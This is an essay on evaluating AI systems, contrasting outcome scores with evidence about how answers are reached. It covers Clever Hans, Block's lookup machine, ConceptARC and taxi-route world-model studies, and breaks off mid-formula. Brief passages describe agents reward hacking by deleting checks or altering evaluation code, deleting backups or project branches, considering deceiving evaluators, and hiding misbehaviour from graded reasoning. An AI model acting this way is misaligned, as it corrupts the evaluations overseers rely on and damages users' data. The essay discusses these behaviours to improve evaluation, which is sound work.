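# Evaluating how AI systems solve open-ended problems

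## What a score measures and what it leaves out

Evaluating an AI system means giving it problems, recording what it produces and judging the result. Developers use evaluations to decide whether a system is ready for release, and regulators increasingly use them to assess risk. Most evaluations end in a number, such as the share of problems solved, which makes systems easy to compare but doesn't show how they arrived at their answers. This may not matter much for a school exercise, but it matters more for problems that nobody has solved yet, because the way a system reached its answer is then often the main reason to believe it.

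### The parts of an evaluation

A *task* is a problem with stated inputs and a stated criterion for success. For example, the task may be to repair a calendar program that skips 29 February in leap years, where success means that the program passes a set of automatic checks. A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of tasks scored the same way, such as repairing 200 faults from 200 different programs. An *outcome score* depends only on final results, so a system that repairs 130 of the 200 faults scores 65%.

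The system in such a test is usually an *agent*, which works toward a goal in steps, using tools and reading the results. Here it would open the files, change a line, run the program, read the error message and try again. The agent's language model only produces text, so engineers add a *scaffold*, which consists of the prompts, tools and control loop that turn the text into actions. The same model may repair more faults when its scaffold lets it run the program than when it can only read the code, so the score measures the model and scaffold together. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, lists scaffold design as one of the extra difficulties of testing agents.

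An agent's *execution record* is the log of everything it received, wrote, did and read back. In its guidance on testing agents, the AI developer Anthropic calls this log a transcript and each attempt at a task a trial. For the calendar program, the record would show whether the agent found the faulty leap-year rule or changed lines at random until the checks passed. The UK's AI Security Institute reads such records alongside pass rates, partly because a bug in the test can make an agent fail when it would otherwise have succeeded.

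If the task also asks for a note explaining the fault to users, automatic checks cannot settle whether the note is clear. Evaluators often give that job to an *LLM judge*, a large language model that labels or grades another system's output or record. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) recommends using a judge from a different model family than the system under test, because models tend to rate their own output too highly.

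*Reward hacking* means raising a score by exploiting how it is computed instead of doing the intended task. The agent might delete the failing check, or write a program that returns the right dates for the dozen years in the checks and wrong answers for all others. The general problem predates AI, and Carro and colleagues cite Goodhart's law for it: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

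An agent's results also vary from one run to the next. The measure *pass^k* is the probability that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed. Tessl's *anthropic evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's guidance, gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts. The agent's chance of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, while its chance of at least one success in three attempts is about 98%. Which figure matters depends on whether the user can discard failed attempts.

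### Open-ended problems

The sum 36 + 59 has one right answer, so a marker needs only the answer key. When a workshop wants to cut a hundred irregular parts from the smallest possible sheet of steel, nobody knows how small that sheet can be. Anyone can rank two layouts by checking that the parts fit and measuring the sheets, but the solver has to decide which layouts to try and when more searching isn't worth the effort.

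A question such as "Why did the fish in this lake die?" requires the solver to decide what to sample, which explanations to rule out, and how much evidence is enough to name a cause. The result can't be measured directly. A grader who read only the last line of each report would give the same mark to an investigator who guessed the right cause and one who established it with evidence.

An *open-ended problem* has no fixed reference answer or known best result, and the solver must choose what to try and when to stop. The steel sheet and the lake are both examples. Carro and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any task where the system must write its own output instead of picking from set options. Under their definition, 36 + 59 would be open-ended if the system had to write in the answer.

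Outcome scores still work for some open-ended problems, and the area of the steel is a perfectly good one. For the lake, a grader needs *process evidence*, meaning evidence about how the solver reached the result, whether from its actions, its written reasoning or its internal computation. (Philosophers dispute how much process should count once the result is right.)

### Two solvers with the same score

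How a solver reaches its answers can matter even in simple addition. A test might contain only two-digit additions whose units digits add up to nine or less, such as 23 + 45 or 61 + 17. A solver that carries correctly and one that drops the ten instead of carrying it would both score 100%, because no sum on the test requires carrying. On 36 + 59, the first would answer 95 and the second 85.

If both units digits are random, the no-carry solver is right 55% of the time. There are 100 possible pairs of units digits. A 0 in the first number can be added to any of the ten digits in the second without a carry, a 1 to nine of them, and so on up to a 9, which can be added only to 0. That makes 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 pairs without a carry.

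Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, gives the general form of the calculation. The average score is

Φ = Σ p(μ) · E[R(μ)]

where μ stands for a single problem, E[R(μ)] is the result the solver can expect on it, and p(μ) is the weight that the problem has in the test. The carry-free test sets p to zero for every sum with a carry. Nothing about the no-carry solver changes between the two tests. Only p does, and Φ falls from 1 to 0.55. Hernández-Orallo also lists the worst-case score, which takes the lowest expected result on any problem. For this solver the worst case is 0, and for the carrying solver it is 1.

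Never carrying is a *shortcut*, a method that gets the score on the tested cases without the ability the test is meant to measure. It works because no problem on the test requires a carry. It is not reward hacking, because the solver doesn't exploit the marking.

Asking the solvers to show their work on the same test would not help much either. On 23 + 45 both write 3 + 5 = 8 and 2 + 4 = 6, so their work looks identical. An examiner has to either change the sums or inspect the solver itself. Only five random additions would catch the no-carry solver about 95 times in 100. Hernández-Orallo calls the other approach white-box evaluation, in which the examiner works out performance by reading the program. For a short adding program this is conclusive. It is also more informative than the 55% figure, because the examiner can list in advance which sums will fail and predict that each answer will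 be exactly ten too low. Hernández-Orallo notes that this becomes difficult or impossible as systems grow more complex, which is why most AI evaluation relies on behaviour alone.

### Clever Hans

The best-known case of a misleading score involves a horse named Hans, which the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten was exhibiting in Berlin in 1904. Hans seemed to do arithmetic, read German, tell the time and know the whole calendar by heart. He gave most of his answers by tapping a forefoot. Several zoologists said they were convinced, and experienced observers looked for secret signals and found none. A commission under the psychologist Carl Stumpf ruled out deliberate tricks.

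In *Clever Hans* (1907), Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst reported varying the test conditions, beginning with whether the questioner knew the answer. When Hans tapped out numerals shown on cards, he was right in 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials in which nobody present did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so no human knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 of 31 when the experimenters repeated them knowing the answers.

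Pfungst next varied whether Hans could see the questioner. Wearing large blinders, Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could still see the questioner, and in about 6% of the 35 in which he could not. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort does not explain the failures.

The cue turned out to be a movement of the head. People who had asked a question leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they unknowingly jerked their heads up slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14.

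Changing a test to remove a cue is informative only if the cue is really gone, and an earlier round of the blinder experiment shows how easily such a control can fail. The blinders von Osten first supplied were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans got 72% of those trials right. Von Osten counted them as unseen, which would have put the horse's success without visual cues at roughly half, far above the 6% that Pfungst found with proper blinders.

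Hans was remarkably good at reading people, not at arithmetic. Observers could not tell the two abilities apart from his ordinary performances, because he could nearly always see a questioner who knew the answer. The carry-free test has a similar limitation, because none of its columns add up to ten or more.

### Testing a task and testing an ability

Hernández-Orallo distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. *Task-oriented evaluation* measures how well a system does a specified job. *Ability-oriented evaluation* tries to measure a property that lets a system do well across a range of jobs, including ones it has not met before. He describes tasks as instruments and abilities as constructs, which cannot be observed directly. Evaluators must define an ability and then find exercises that require it. A specialised system may need only task-oriented tests, and Hernández-Orallo reserves ability-oriented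 evaluation for general systems.

Hernández-Orallo's most telling example is a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003. It averaged about 96 over twelve IQ tests, close to the human average of 100, by recognising the type of question and switching to a routine written for that type. Sanghi and Dowe had seen the kinds of question beforehand and stated that the program was not intelligent. Keeping the questions secret would have stopped this program. Hernández-Orallo's deeper objection is that psychologists established the link between IQ questions and abilities by studying only humans, so even an unseen test might measure something else in a machine. A chapter in the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* also rejects using human tests directly to measure AI's abilities.

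Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, uses a set of mazes to show what an ability-oriented result might look like. A task-oriented report states the percentage of mazes solved, while an ability-oriented report states the largest maze that the system solves reliably. Adding easy mazes to the set raises the percentage but does not change the size limit. Similarly, "adds correctly whenever the units come to nine or less" describes the no-carry solver on every possible test, though its score can be anywhere from 0 to 100% depending on the test. Such descriptions take more work because the evaluator has to know what makes one instance harder than another, which is obvious for sums but not for the lake.

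Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, doubt that the distinction between specialised and general systems settles which test to use. Many specialised systems, such as delivery robots, work among people and other machines in changing conditions, and need broader abilities to succeed there. This seems right for agents too. But Hernández-Orallo allows for a gradual scale from narrow to broad classes of task, so the disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. Meertens and colleagues also give a usable standard for crediting a system with an ability: it must succeed reliably, across a range of conditions, and not by coincidence. The no-carry solver meets that standard for "adding columns of digits" but not for "adding numbers", so a claim about ability has to name the range of conditions it covers.

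### From score to ability, usefulness and safe use

Readers tend to infer from a high score that the system has the ability in question, that it will be useful, and that people can use it safely. Published guidance offers limited help with these inferences. NAAIMES leaves the interpretation of results outside the scope of its best-practice document. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments from NIST, the US standards institute, says that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge".

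The inference from score to ability depends on *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Statistics can partly help. A NIST report sets out a way to estimate "generalized accuracy", which a summary on the website Future Ethics distinguishes from accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark. But if no question in an arithmetic benchmark requires carrying, the results contain no data on that skill, and a carefully calculated margin of error cannot make up for the gap. A score can also understate ability. Burden gives the example of a dog, which would score nothing on a written intelligence test because it cannot read, whatever else it can do.

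A system that adds numbers perfectly is still of little use to a bookkeeper if it cannot read the photographed receipts the numbers come from. Burden treats evaluation as prediction. Calling a system fit for purpose means predicting how it will do on future cases, and that prediction holds only if the test resembles the place of use. Testing every possible case soon becomes impractical. If a task varies along three features with ten settings each, there are 1,000 combinations, and with six features there are a million. An average over a sample of them can also hide where the system fails. Burden asks how to judge a chess program that beats the world champion but loses to an amateur.

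Safe use requires another kind of evidence, because an outcome score may not reflect harm at all. An agent could repair a damaged database, pass every check and delete the backups along the way. Burden's formal account allows for this by letting the result of a trial be a list of numbers, such as one for performance and another for safety. Even then, when a single failure can be disastrous, the worst case is more relevant than the average. The worst case is also much harder to establish, because a tester who has seen no harmful action in a thousand trials may not have tried the conditions that produce one. A more capable agent can also do more damage with the same access.

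## Arguments for and against judging how a problem is solved

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of behaviour, the imitation game, because he expected attempts to define "machine" and "think" to end in endless dispute. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. The result does not depend on how the machine produces its replies. Most AI benchmarks still follow that principle, and the debate over whether they should is largely about Turing's reasons for it.

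### Turing's test and Block's machine

Turing knew of the complaint that a machine might produce the right words without thinking or feeling anything. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that nobody can check whether other people have thoughts and feelings either. Konigsberg (2026) objects in *Beyond Behavior* that we have much more evidence about people. When a woman says she is in pain, her listeners also know that she has a nervous system, a body that can be injured and a childhood in which she learned what the word means. With a machine, they have only the words. This is a fair objection to Turing's comparison, but it leaves open what other evidence about a machine would help.

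Ned Block began *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) with the practical objection that the result of Turing's test depends on the judge. A harsh judge may reject an intelligent machine for its machine-like style, and a gullible one may accept almost anything. Joseph Weizenbaum had written a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words, so that any mention of a father could prompt a question about the user's father. Even so, his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore considered a better definition that did not involve a judge, in which conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

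Block's counterexample, which Konigsberg treats as the standard one, is a machine that meets this definition with a lookup table. If a conversation has a maximum length, the number of possible conversations is finite, so programmers could in principle write down a sensible reply for every point in every one of them. The machine would find the conversation so far in its table and print the stored reply, without working anything out. Block concluded that two systems could match in everything they do and would do while only one of them was intelligent, a doctrine he called *psychologism*.

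Philosophers still dispute the argument. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later paper, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. Evaluators don't have to settle this dispute, because nobody can build the machine. A judge who types 100 characters, using only letters and spaces, can produce 27¹⁰⁰ (about 10¹⁴³) different messages, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that copes with arbitrary remarks must therefore use a method that needs less storage than looking up each reply.

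A published benchmark of 500 questions, however, fits into a table, and a system that has stored the answers will get full marks. So Block's machine is a poor model of a system that keeps answering new questions, but quite a good model of how a fixed public test can go wrong.

### The comparison with behaviourism

Konigsberg generalises Block's point. An evaluator who sees only an output cannot tell which of the mechanisms that could have produced it was at work. The answer 95 to the sum 36 + 59 could come from carrying the ten, from a stored answer or from a guess. Konigsberg concludes that better benchmarks cannot solve this problem if they still judge only outputs, and that AI evaluation is repeating a mistake from psychology. From 1913, when John Watson declared that psychology should study only observable behaviour, until the late 1950s, behaviourists treated internal mental processes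 as outside science. They could record that a child said "goed" but could not explain it, because the explanation is a rule in the child's head.

The experiments that ended this period are an example of what Konigsberg calls for. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether both depicted the same three-dimensional object. The time people took to answer increased linearly with the angle between the two views, by roughly one second for every 60 degrees. That is the pattern we would expect if people rotated a mental image at a steady speed, but not if they compared lists of features. Counting right and wrong answers would not have revealed this pattern.

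Response times are also behaviour, however. Shepard and Metzler did not observe mental processes directly. They recorded something more informative than the answer, and they had rival theories that predicted different results. Konigsberg's main AI example also relies on behaviour. In a 2023 experiment, researchers added an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems and marked the models' answers. The scores of GPT-3.5 and other models fell by more than 20 percentage points in some conditions. Konigsberg counts this as evidence about process, which seems right, but it means that better behavioural tests can supply some of that evidence.

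The carry-free additions still support a narrower point, that a score on one fixed set of problems cannot distinguish methods that give the same answers on that set. Konigsberg also proposes a way to design tests that can distinguish them. An examiner mixes problems that have a familiar structure and new content with problems that have a new structure and familiar content. A solver that applies principles should find the familiar structures easier, while one that matches problems to remembered examples should do better with the familiar content. The examiner then learns more about the solver's method from which problems it fails than from its total score.

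The analogy is weaker as a description of current practice. The UK's AI Security Institute already reads agents' records alongside their pass rates, although Konigsberg writes as if the field had ruled out questions about process. Konigsberg also points out that engineers can inspect a network's internal values directly, which psychologists of the 1950s could not do with a brain. But nobody doubted that people have mental processes, whereas it is still unsettled whether "reasoning" is the right word for what happens in a neural network.

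### Four reasons to look at the method

Four separate concerns tend to run together in this debate:

- a finite test fits many methods;
- some results count as knowledge only if someone reached them properly;
- the method determines what happens on new tasks;
- a correct result can hide unacceptable steps.

More outcome testing would deal with some of these much better than with others.

Many methods can pass any finite test, but further outcome tests can usually rule out enough of them. For example, a handful of random additions exposes a solver that never carries. No number of tests can narrow the possible mechanisms to one, but an evaluator rarely needs that. Two correct adding programs deserve the same mark even if one works from left to right and the other from right to left. Evaluators need process evidence when nobody can think of a case that would separate a good method from a bad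 one, or when there are too many cases to try.

A result can be true without counting as knowledge. Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, imagines a historical report in which every citation is genuine and every factual check succeeds, but the central causal claim repeats another historian's without returning to the counterevidence in the original documents. The claim may be true, but the report gives no good reason to treat it as established. Jing asks for public conditions that let readers go back to the materials, see how counterexamples changed the judgement and know what would lead to its withdrawal.

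Judging how a problem was solved does not require a full history of how the solver got there. An investigator might dream that copper killed the fish in a lake. If she then measures the copper and rules out the other explanations, the dream does not weaken her conclusion. No one needs to know how a solver found a steel-cutting layout that fits on a smaller sheet, or a mathematical proof that a machine has checked.

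But sometimes the finished result does not contain enough to check. Nobody can go back and sample last July's water. A report may also leave out the analyses that failed. Suppose an agent tests 20 harmless substances for a link with the fish deaths, using the common 5% threshold for a chance finding. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one substance looks guilty is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A report that presents only that substance would look just like the report of an agent that had tested one substance and found a link. The reader needs the record of what the agent tried, and more outcome tests would not supply it. (A broader claim, that AI-generated science lacks justification altogether, rests on similar worries.)

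Concern about new tasks falls somewhere between these. Konigsberg gives the example of a diagnostic tool used on a patient whose combination of symptoms appears nowhere in the medical literature. A tool that works out what the symptoms mean together may diagnose the patient correctly, while one that matches patients to past cases may not. But an evaluator with enough unusual patients could measure this outcome without knowing anything about the tool's method. Process evidence is useful when such cases are rare, dangerous to test or still in the future.

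A finding about how a system solves problems also has to be specific enough to help us predict its results. If we know that a solver never carries when adding, we can expect it to fail on sums that require carrying. Knowing that a solver "reasons" helps us predict very little until someone specifies which problems a solver that reasons would get right and one that doesn't would get wrong.

The strongest argument for examining how a system solves a problem is that it can take unacceptable steps that its final answer or score doesn't reveal. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compare an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators before answering honestly with one that gives the same answer without ever considering deception. They also compare two coding agents that both score zero, one because of a small syntax error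 and the other because it deleted a whole branch of a project.

Evaluators could catch the deletion with a wider outcome test that checks what remains after each run. This works for harms that they have anticipated and that leave a trace. It would not catch an agent that opens a confidential file, reads it and closes it again, which someone could detect only by looking at what the agent did.

### Learning, breadth and process

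Some researchers answer these concerns by changing what evaluators measure. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. If two systems both reach 90% on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, one after ten examples and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition. Block's table would do badly because the programmers put in all its skill beforehand.

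Chollet designed ARC, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, to resist memorisation. Konigsberg points out that the grader still checks only whether the finished pattern is correct. But to apply Chollet's definition of intelligence, an examiner needs more than the score. They also need to know what the system was trained on, and outsiders often don't.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that evaluation should leave out intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests: *generality*, that a system should do well across many tasks; *stability*, that some fixed set of tasks represents ability; and *realism*, that success comes from a real inner property called intelligence. They argue that evaluation needs only generality.

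Dhar and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who trains for the whole range succeeds. The one who focuses on handball and badminton gets a robot that fails at polo, and the one who looks for a single "athletic intelligence" finds that none fits the conflicting demands of the three games. The example is a good argument against fixed task sets but a weaker one against realism. They describe the successful robot as having learned a representation that transfers flexibly across all the tasks, which sounds rather like the shared inner ability they want to do without.

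Their measure of generality starts with the same kind of weighted average as Hernández-Orallo's Φ. Dhar and colleagues add that an average is not enough, because one system might fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. Evaluators should therefore plot the success rate ψ(h) at each level of difficulty h. To summarise the curve, they define a spread S and take 1/S as the measure of generality. For separate difficulty levels, their formula becomes

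S² = Σ (h − h̄)² · ψ(h)

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks that the system solves.

The curve is more useful than this summary of it. In a test with ten levels of difficulty, one system might solve everything at levels 1 to 5 and another everything at levels 6 to 10, so both average 50%. For both, S² is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10, which gives a generality of about 0.32. The formula therefore doesn't distinguish between the kinds of system that Dhar and colleagues use to motivate it. A third system that solves only levels 1 to 3 has an S² of 2 and a generality of about 0.71, which makes it the most "general" of the three.

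Testing widely and looking at the whole curve is still good advice. It addresses much of the concern about new tasks without any process evidence, though how much depends on how many different tasks the test includes. Another thousand arithmetic questions, for example, would help little in predicting how a system will draft a contract. Dhar and colleagues claim that the error of an estimate shrinks as the total number of questions across all tasks grows, but an earlier step in their proof has a term that shrinks only as the number of tasks grows.

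Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, take nearly the opposite position. For them intelligence consists in the activity of attempting, failing and revising, and a finished answer is only its trace. They call two systems weakly equivalent if their outputs match. Hard equivalence requires the same algorithm running on the same basic operations, which they reject as a goal because a brain and a language model need not share either. Between the two they place strong equivalence, where systems match on seven features of process:

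- producing and revising attempts;
- returning to the work over time and building on earlier attempts;
- staying with uncertainty instead of settling too early;
- changing course when the material resists;
- judging which problems are worth solving;
- answering to other people;
- being changed by the work.

Their best illustration is Centaur, a language model that other researchers published in 2025 after training it on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted people's choices on new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still matched people's choices when researchers removed the instructions or made them misleading, which suggests that it could match human choices without using what the instructions meant.

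Richardson and colleagues propose "process audits" that score people and machines on these features. One audit tests whether the solver notices that a problem lacks the information needed for a single answer. A solver with a worse answer could get the higher process score. Richardson and colleagues have not yet run the audits, but they classified nine kinds of agentic system by their own judgement and concluded that none decides for itself which problem is worth solving.

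This definition of intelligence is a proposal about how to use a word, so no audit could show it to be true or false. It is more useful to ask whether the features predict better results or fewer harms. Noticing that a question has no single answer would plainly help someone investigating why fish died in a lake. Being changed by the work matters less there, since a model whose internal settings stay fixed might still find the cause. Until someone shows that a feature does predict better results or fewer harms, a low score on it does not count against a system.

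### The case for judging by outcomes

One argument against judging how a problem is solved is that people use a tool for its results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, and they were right to rely on what happened to their patients. Someone who asks an agent for a working calendar program or a smaller steel sheet is in a similar position. An account of the method may be interesting, but it doesn't make a good result any better.

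The case against judging how a problem is solved is stronger for open-ended problems. Nobody knows the best method in advance, so an evaluator who marks down unexpected methods penalises the discoveries that made the problem worth setting. People also have a poor record of predicting which methods will work well. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and found that general methods using large amounts of computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge.

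An evaluator who awarded marks for human-like chess in the early 1990s would have favoured the approach that lost. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, and researchers who had spent years building human understanding of chess into their programs complained that this was not how people played. The same pattern appeared in Go about twenty years later, and Sutton finds similar histories in speech recognition and computer vision.

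Demanding familiar methods may also be prejudice. Block made this point even though he believed that inner processing matters. He imagined Martians who trade with humans, write for human journals and make films that humans enjoy, but turn out to have quite different psychological mechanisms. He wrote that denying them intelligence for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism".

There is also a practical risk that developers who reward a good process will get one that only looks good. Richardson and colleagues report that grading the steps of a model's written reasoning during training can teach the model to leave misbehaviour out of its reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

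Most of this counts against requiring human-like methods, but an evaluator can examine a method without requiring it to be human-like. For example, an evaluator can check whether an agent deleted the backups without a theory of how people repair databases. Sutton was also writing about how to build systems, and his best examples come from games with unusually good outcome tests. The rules determine who has won, new games bring new positions, and the opponent looks for weaknesses. A problem like a lake full of dead fish has no comparable test. Sutton ends by asking for "AI agents that can discover like we can" rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered, and a score on a fixed test cannot be used to distinguish the two.

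An agent that solves a problem by an unforeseen method has still solved it, but evaluators have to establish that it did. Suppose an agent reports a steel layout 3% smaller than any known before. It may have found a new way to fit the parts together, or it may have altered the program that measures the sheet. The second is realistic, since Kirgis and colleagues cite cases in which agents modified evaluation code to report success. Evaluators can check the steel layout by measuring the sheet again with an unaltered program, without examining the agent's method. Where no independent measurement exists, they can tell whether the agent succeeded only from the record of what it did.

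The aspirin example depends on decades of outcomes among people who took the drug, including its side effects. AI models rarely build up a comparable history, because developers often replace them within months and users keep using them in new settings. Konigsberg accepts that outcome tests are enough for judging whether a system works reliably under the conditions tested. He asks for more than outcome tests when the system moves to other conditions, or when someone claims that it reasons or understands. This division seems sensible, except that harmful steps also matter under the tested conditions.

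Evaluators can also separate good objections to a method from prejudice by asking what results to expect if the objection is right. According to Sutton, the disappointed chess researchers of 1997 complained that brute-force search was not a general strategy and that people did not play chess that way. The first complaint was a claim about other tasks, and the later success of large-scale search in Go counted against it. The second was true but gave no reason to expect a program that used brute-force search to lose.

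## Changing the task to see what was learned

In a *controlled variation*, an evaluator keeps the rule that determines the right answer, changes something the rule does not depend on, and checks whether the solver still succeeds. Suppose a word problem says that Ana has 36 stamps and buys 59 more. If the evaluator renames her Ravi and turns the stamps into bolts, the answer is still 95. A solver that adds should do as well as before, but one that stored the original question with its answer may fail. The evaluator also needs a change that alters the answer, such as 59 to 58, because a solver that always prints 95 would pass every renamed version.

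A drop in success after the renaming suggests that the solver relied on something other than the rule. But the evaluator has to exclude some less interesting explanations:

- the difference is luck;
- the new version is harder for any solver, perhaps because its sentences are longer;
- the solver found the answer but could not deliver it in the required form;
- the change altered the rule by accident, or left the problem with no solution.

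Luck alone can produce a sizeable drop. On 50 questions with a true success rate of 80%, scores on two equally hard versions differ by more than eight points about a quarter of the time. Giving the new version to a solver known to use the rule, such as a person or an ordinary computer program, helps to check the other explanations. So does making a similar change that leaves the suspected cue in place, which is why the horse Pfungst tested wore blinders even in trials where it could see the questioner. Evaluators also vary agents' tasks by rewording instructions or making a tool fail, though mostly to measure reliability.

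### Right answers from unintended rules

Chollet's ARC puzzles show a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler collection in the same format, organised around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on ConceptARC's 480 puzzles: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. All three write out reasoning before they answer. They had to produce the finished grid and state the rule in words.

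The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude stated this rule. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the digit that represents their colour, and removing the first two. These digits are arbitrary and exist only because the models receive each grid as a table of digits. Gemini's rule fitted every example shown, so the researchers classed it as correct but unintended, although it gave the wrong result on the test grid.

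With grids as text and access to Python, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, slightly more than the 73% people got in an earlier study. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The stated rules make it doubtful that o3 is as good as people at this kind of abstraction, despite its higher score.

The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. On the extreme assumption that all of those rules were shortcuts, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. People also saw pictures instead of digits, and nobody has tested whether they would take the same shortcuts with digits.

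A model's stated rule may differ from the one it used. Beger and colleagues found that the model's grid matched its stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked. This suggests that models use the rules they state, but a model could also write a rule to fit a grid it had already chosen. When they ran each model three times on a smaller set, its rule for a given puzzle fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of eligible cases, so a model can't be said to have a single rule for each puzzle.

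The researchers also showed the models pictures of the grids, which leaves the intended rule unchanged. With Python, o3's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 29.2%, and without it from 77.1% to 5.6%. At least part of the drop came from trouble reading and redrawing the grids, not from missing the rule. The models often misjudged the size of the grid in a picture, and o3 with Python stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced correct grids for only 29.2%. The drop therefore doesn't show that o3 had learned only about tables of digits and nothing about "inside" or "above".

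In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) varied the test grid instead of the format. They wrote each puzzle as a small program, which let them produce ten test grids per rule, compared with three in the original collection. They made 1,600 new puzzles and gave them to models that anyone can download. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids, but every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

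If a model either applied the right rule perfectly or failed completely, it would get all ten grids right on about 63% of puzzles. If it had an independent 63.5% chance of getting each grid right, it would do so on 0.635¹⁰, or about 1%. The actual share of puzzles lies between the two. The models may often find a rule that works for most grids but not all, or they may find the right rule and make mistakes applying it. The grid scores can't distinguish these explanations, but the results with pictures suggest that mistakes in applying the rule are a serious possibility.

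### Taxi routes and detours

Researchers can test a model more strictly when they know everything the correct rule allows. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the street map of Manhattan. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on directions for taxi rides, without ever showing them a map. Each sequence named a starting point and a destination, then listed the turns ("north, north-east, east"). A network trained on shortest routes proposed a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and 97% of the routes it produced for new trips were the shortest possible. By these measures, the network appears to have learned the map.

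Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to explain why legal next turns are weak evidence. Players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, and a move is legal if its column is not full. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, yet its choice is legal in more than 99% of positions. Evaluators need long sequences of moves to detect that it ignores the board.

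The researchers therefore compared whole continuations. Two routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination should allow the same onward journeys. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 on this test, where a perfect map scores 1. A larger network trained on random walks through the city scored 0.50, although it was almost perfect at telling different places apart.

The researchers then added detours, which a driver with a map would handle by planning a new route each time. They replaced some of the network's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination. Without detours, the shortest-route network produced valid routes for 99% of trips. That fell to 66% when they replaced 1% of its turns, 6% when they replaced 10%, and zero when they replaced half. The random-walk network did far better, still producing valid routes for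 51% of trips when they replaced 75% of its turns.

The researchers also reconstructed a map from the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets. To test whether the network had learned the correct map and only made occasional errors, they added random errors at the same rate to correct routes and reconstructed a map from those. That map was much closer to Manhattan.

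That control rules out random slips but not systematic ones. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examines the inside of a random-walk network and reports that it contained an accurate map and used it to choose turns. In the paper's account, the network sometimes lost track of its position, especially late in a trip when it was still far from its destination. This situation was rare in training, where trips started about nine moves from their goal, while the trips used to reconstruct the map were typically 32 moves long at the shortest. When the researchers strengthened the network's internal signal for its true position, success in their version of the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

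The improvement is modest, so losing track of position was probably not the only problem. The defence also does not extend to the network trained on shortest routes, where the position could be reliably read off at only 12.7% of intersections, against 99.6% for the random-walk network. The original conclusion therefore still looks right for the shortest-route network, which failed after very few detours. The random-walk network seems to have failed in the same way for a different reason, which no one could have identified from the routes alone.

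### How a model learns something new

Evaluators can also teach the model a related task from a few examples, instead of changing one it already knows. Many rules will fit those examples, and the kind of rule that a learner tends to pick is its *inductive bias*. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a test around this bias.

In the board game Othello, for example, many sequences of moves lead to the same board. The researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the model further on a small number of games with their labels. They then asked it to label other games, and repeated the procedure with new random labels. A model that treats a game as a way of reaching a board should give two games the same label whenever they end on the same board. For two games x and x′, and a model's prediction m, the researchers estimate

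R = P( m(x) = m(x′) | same board )

D = P( m(x) ≠ m(x′) | different boards )

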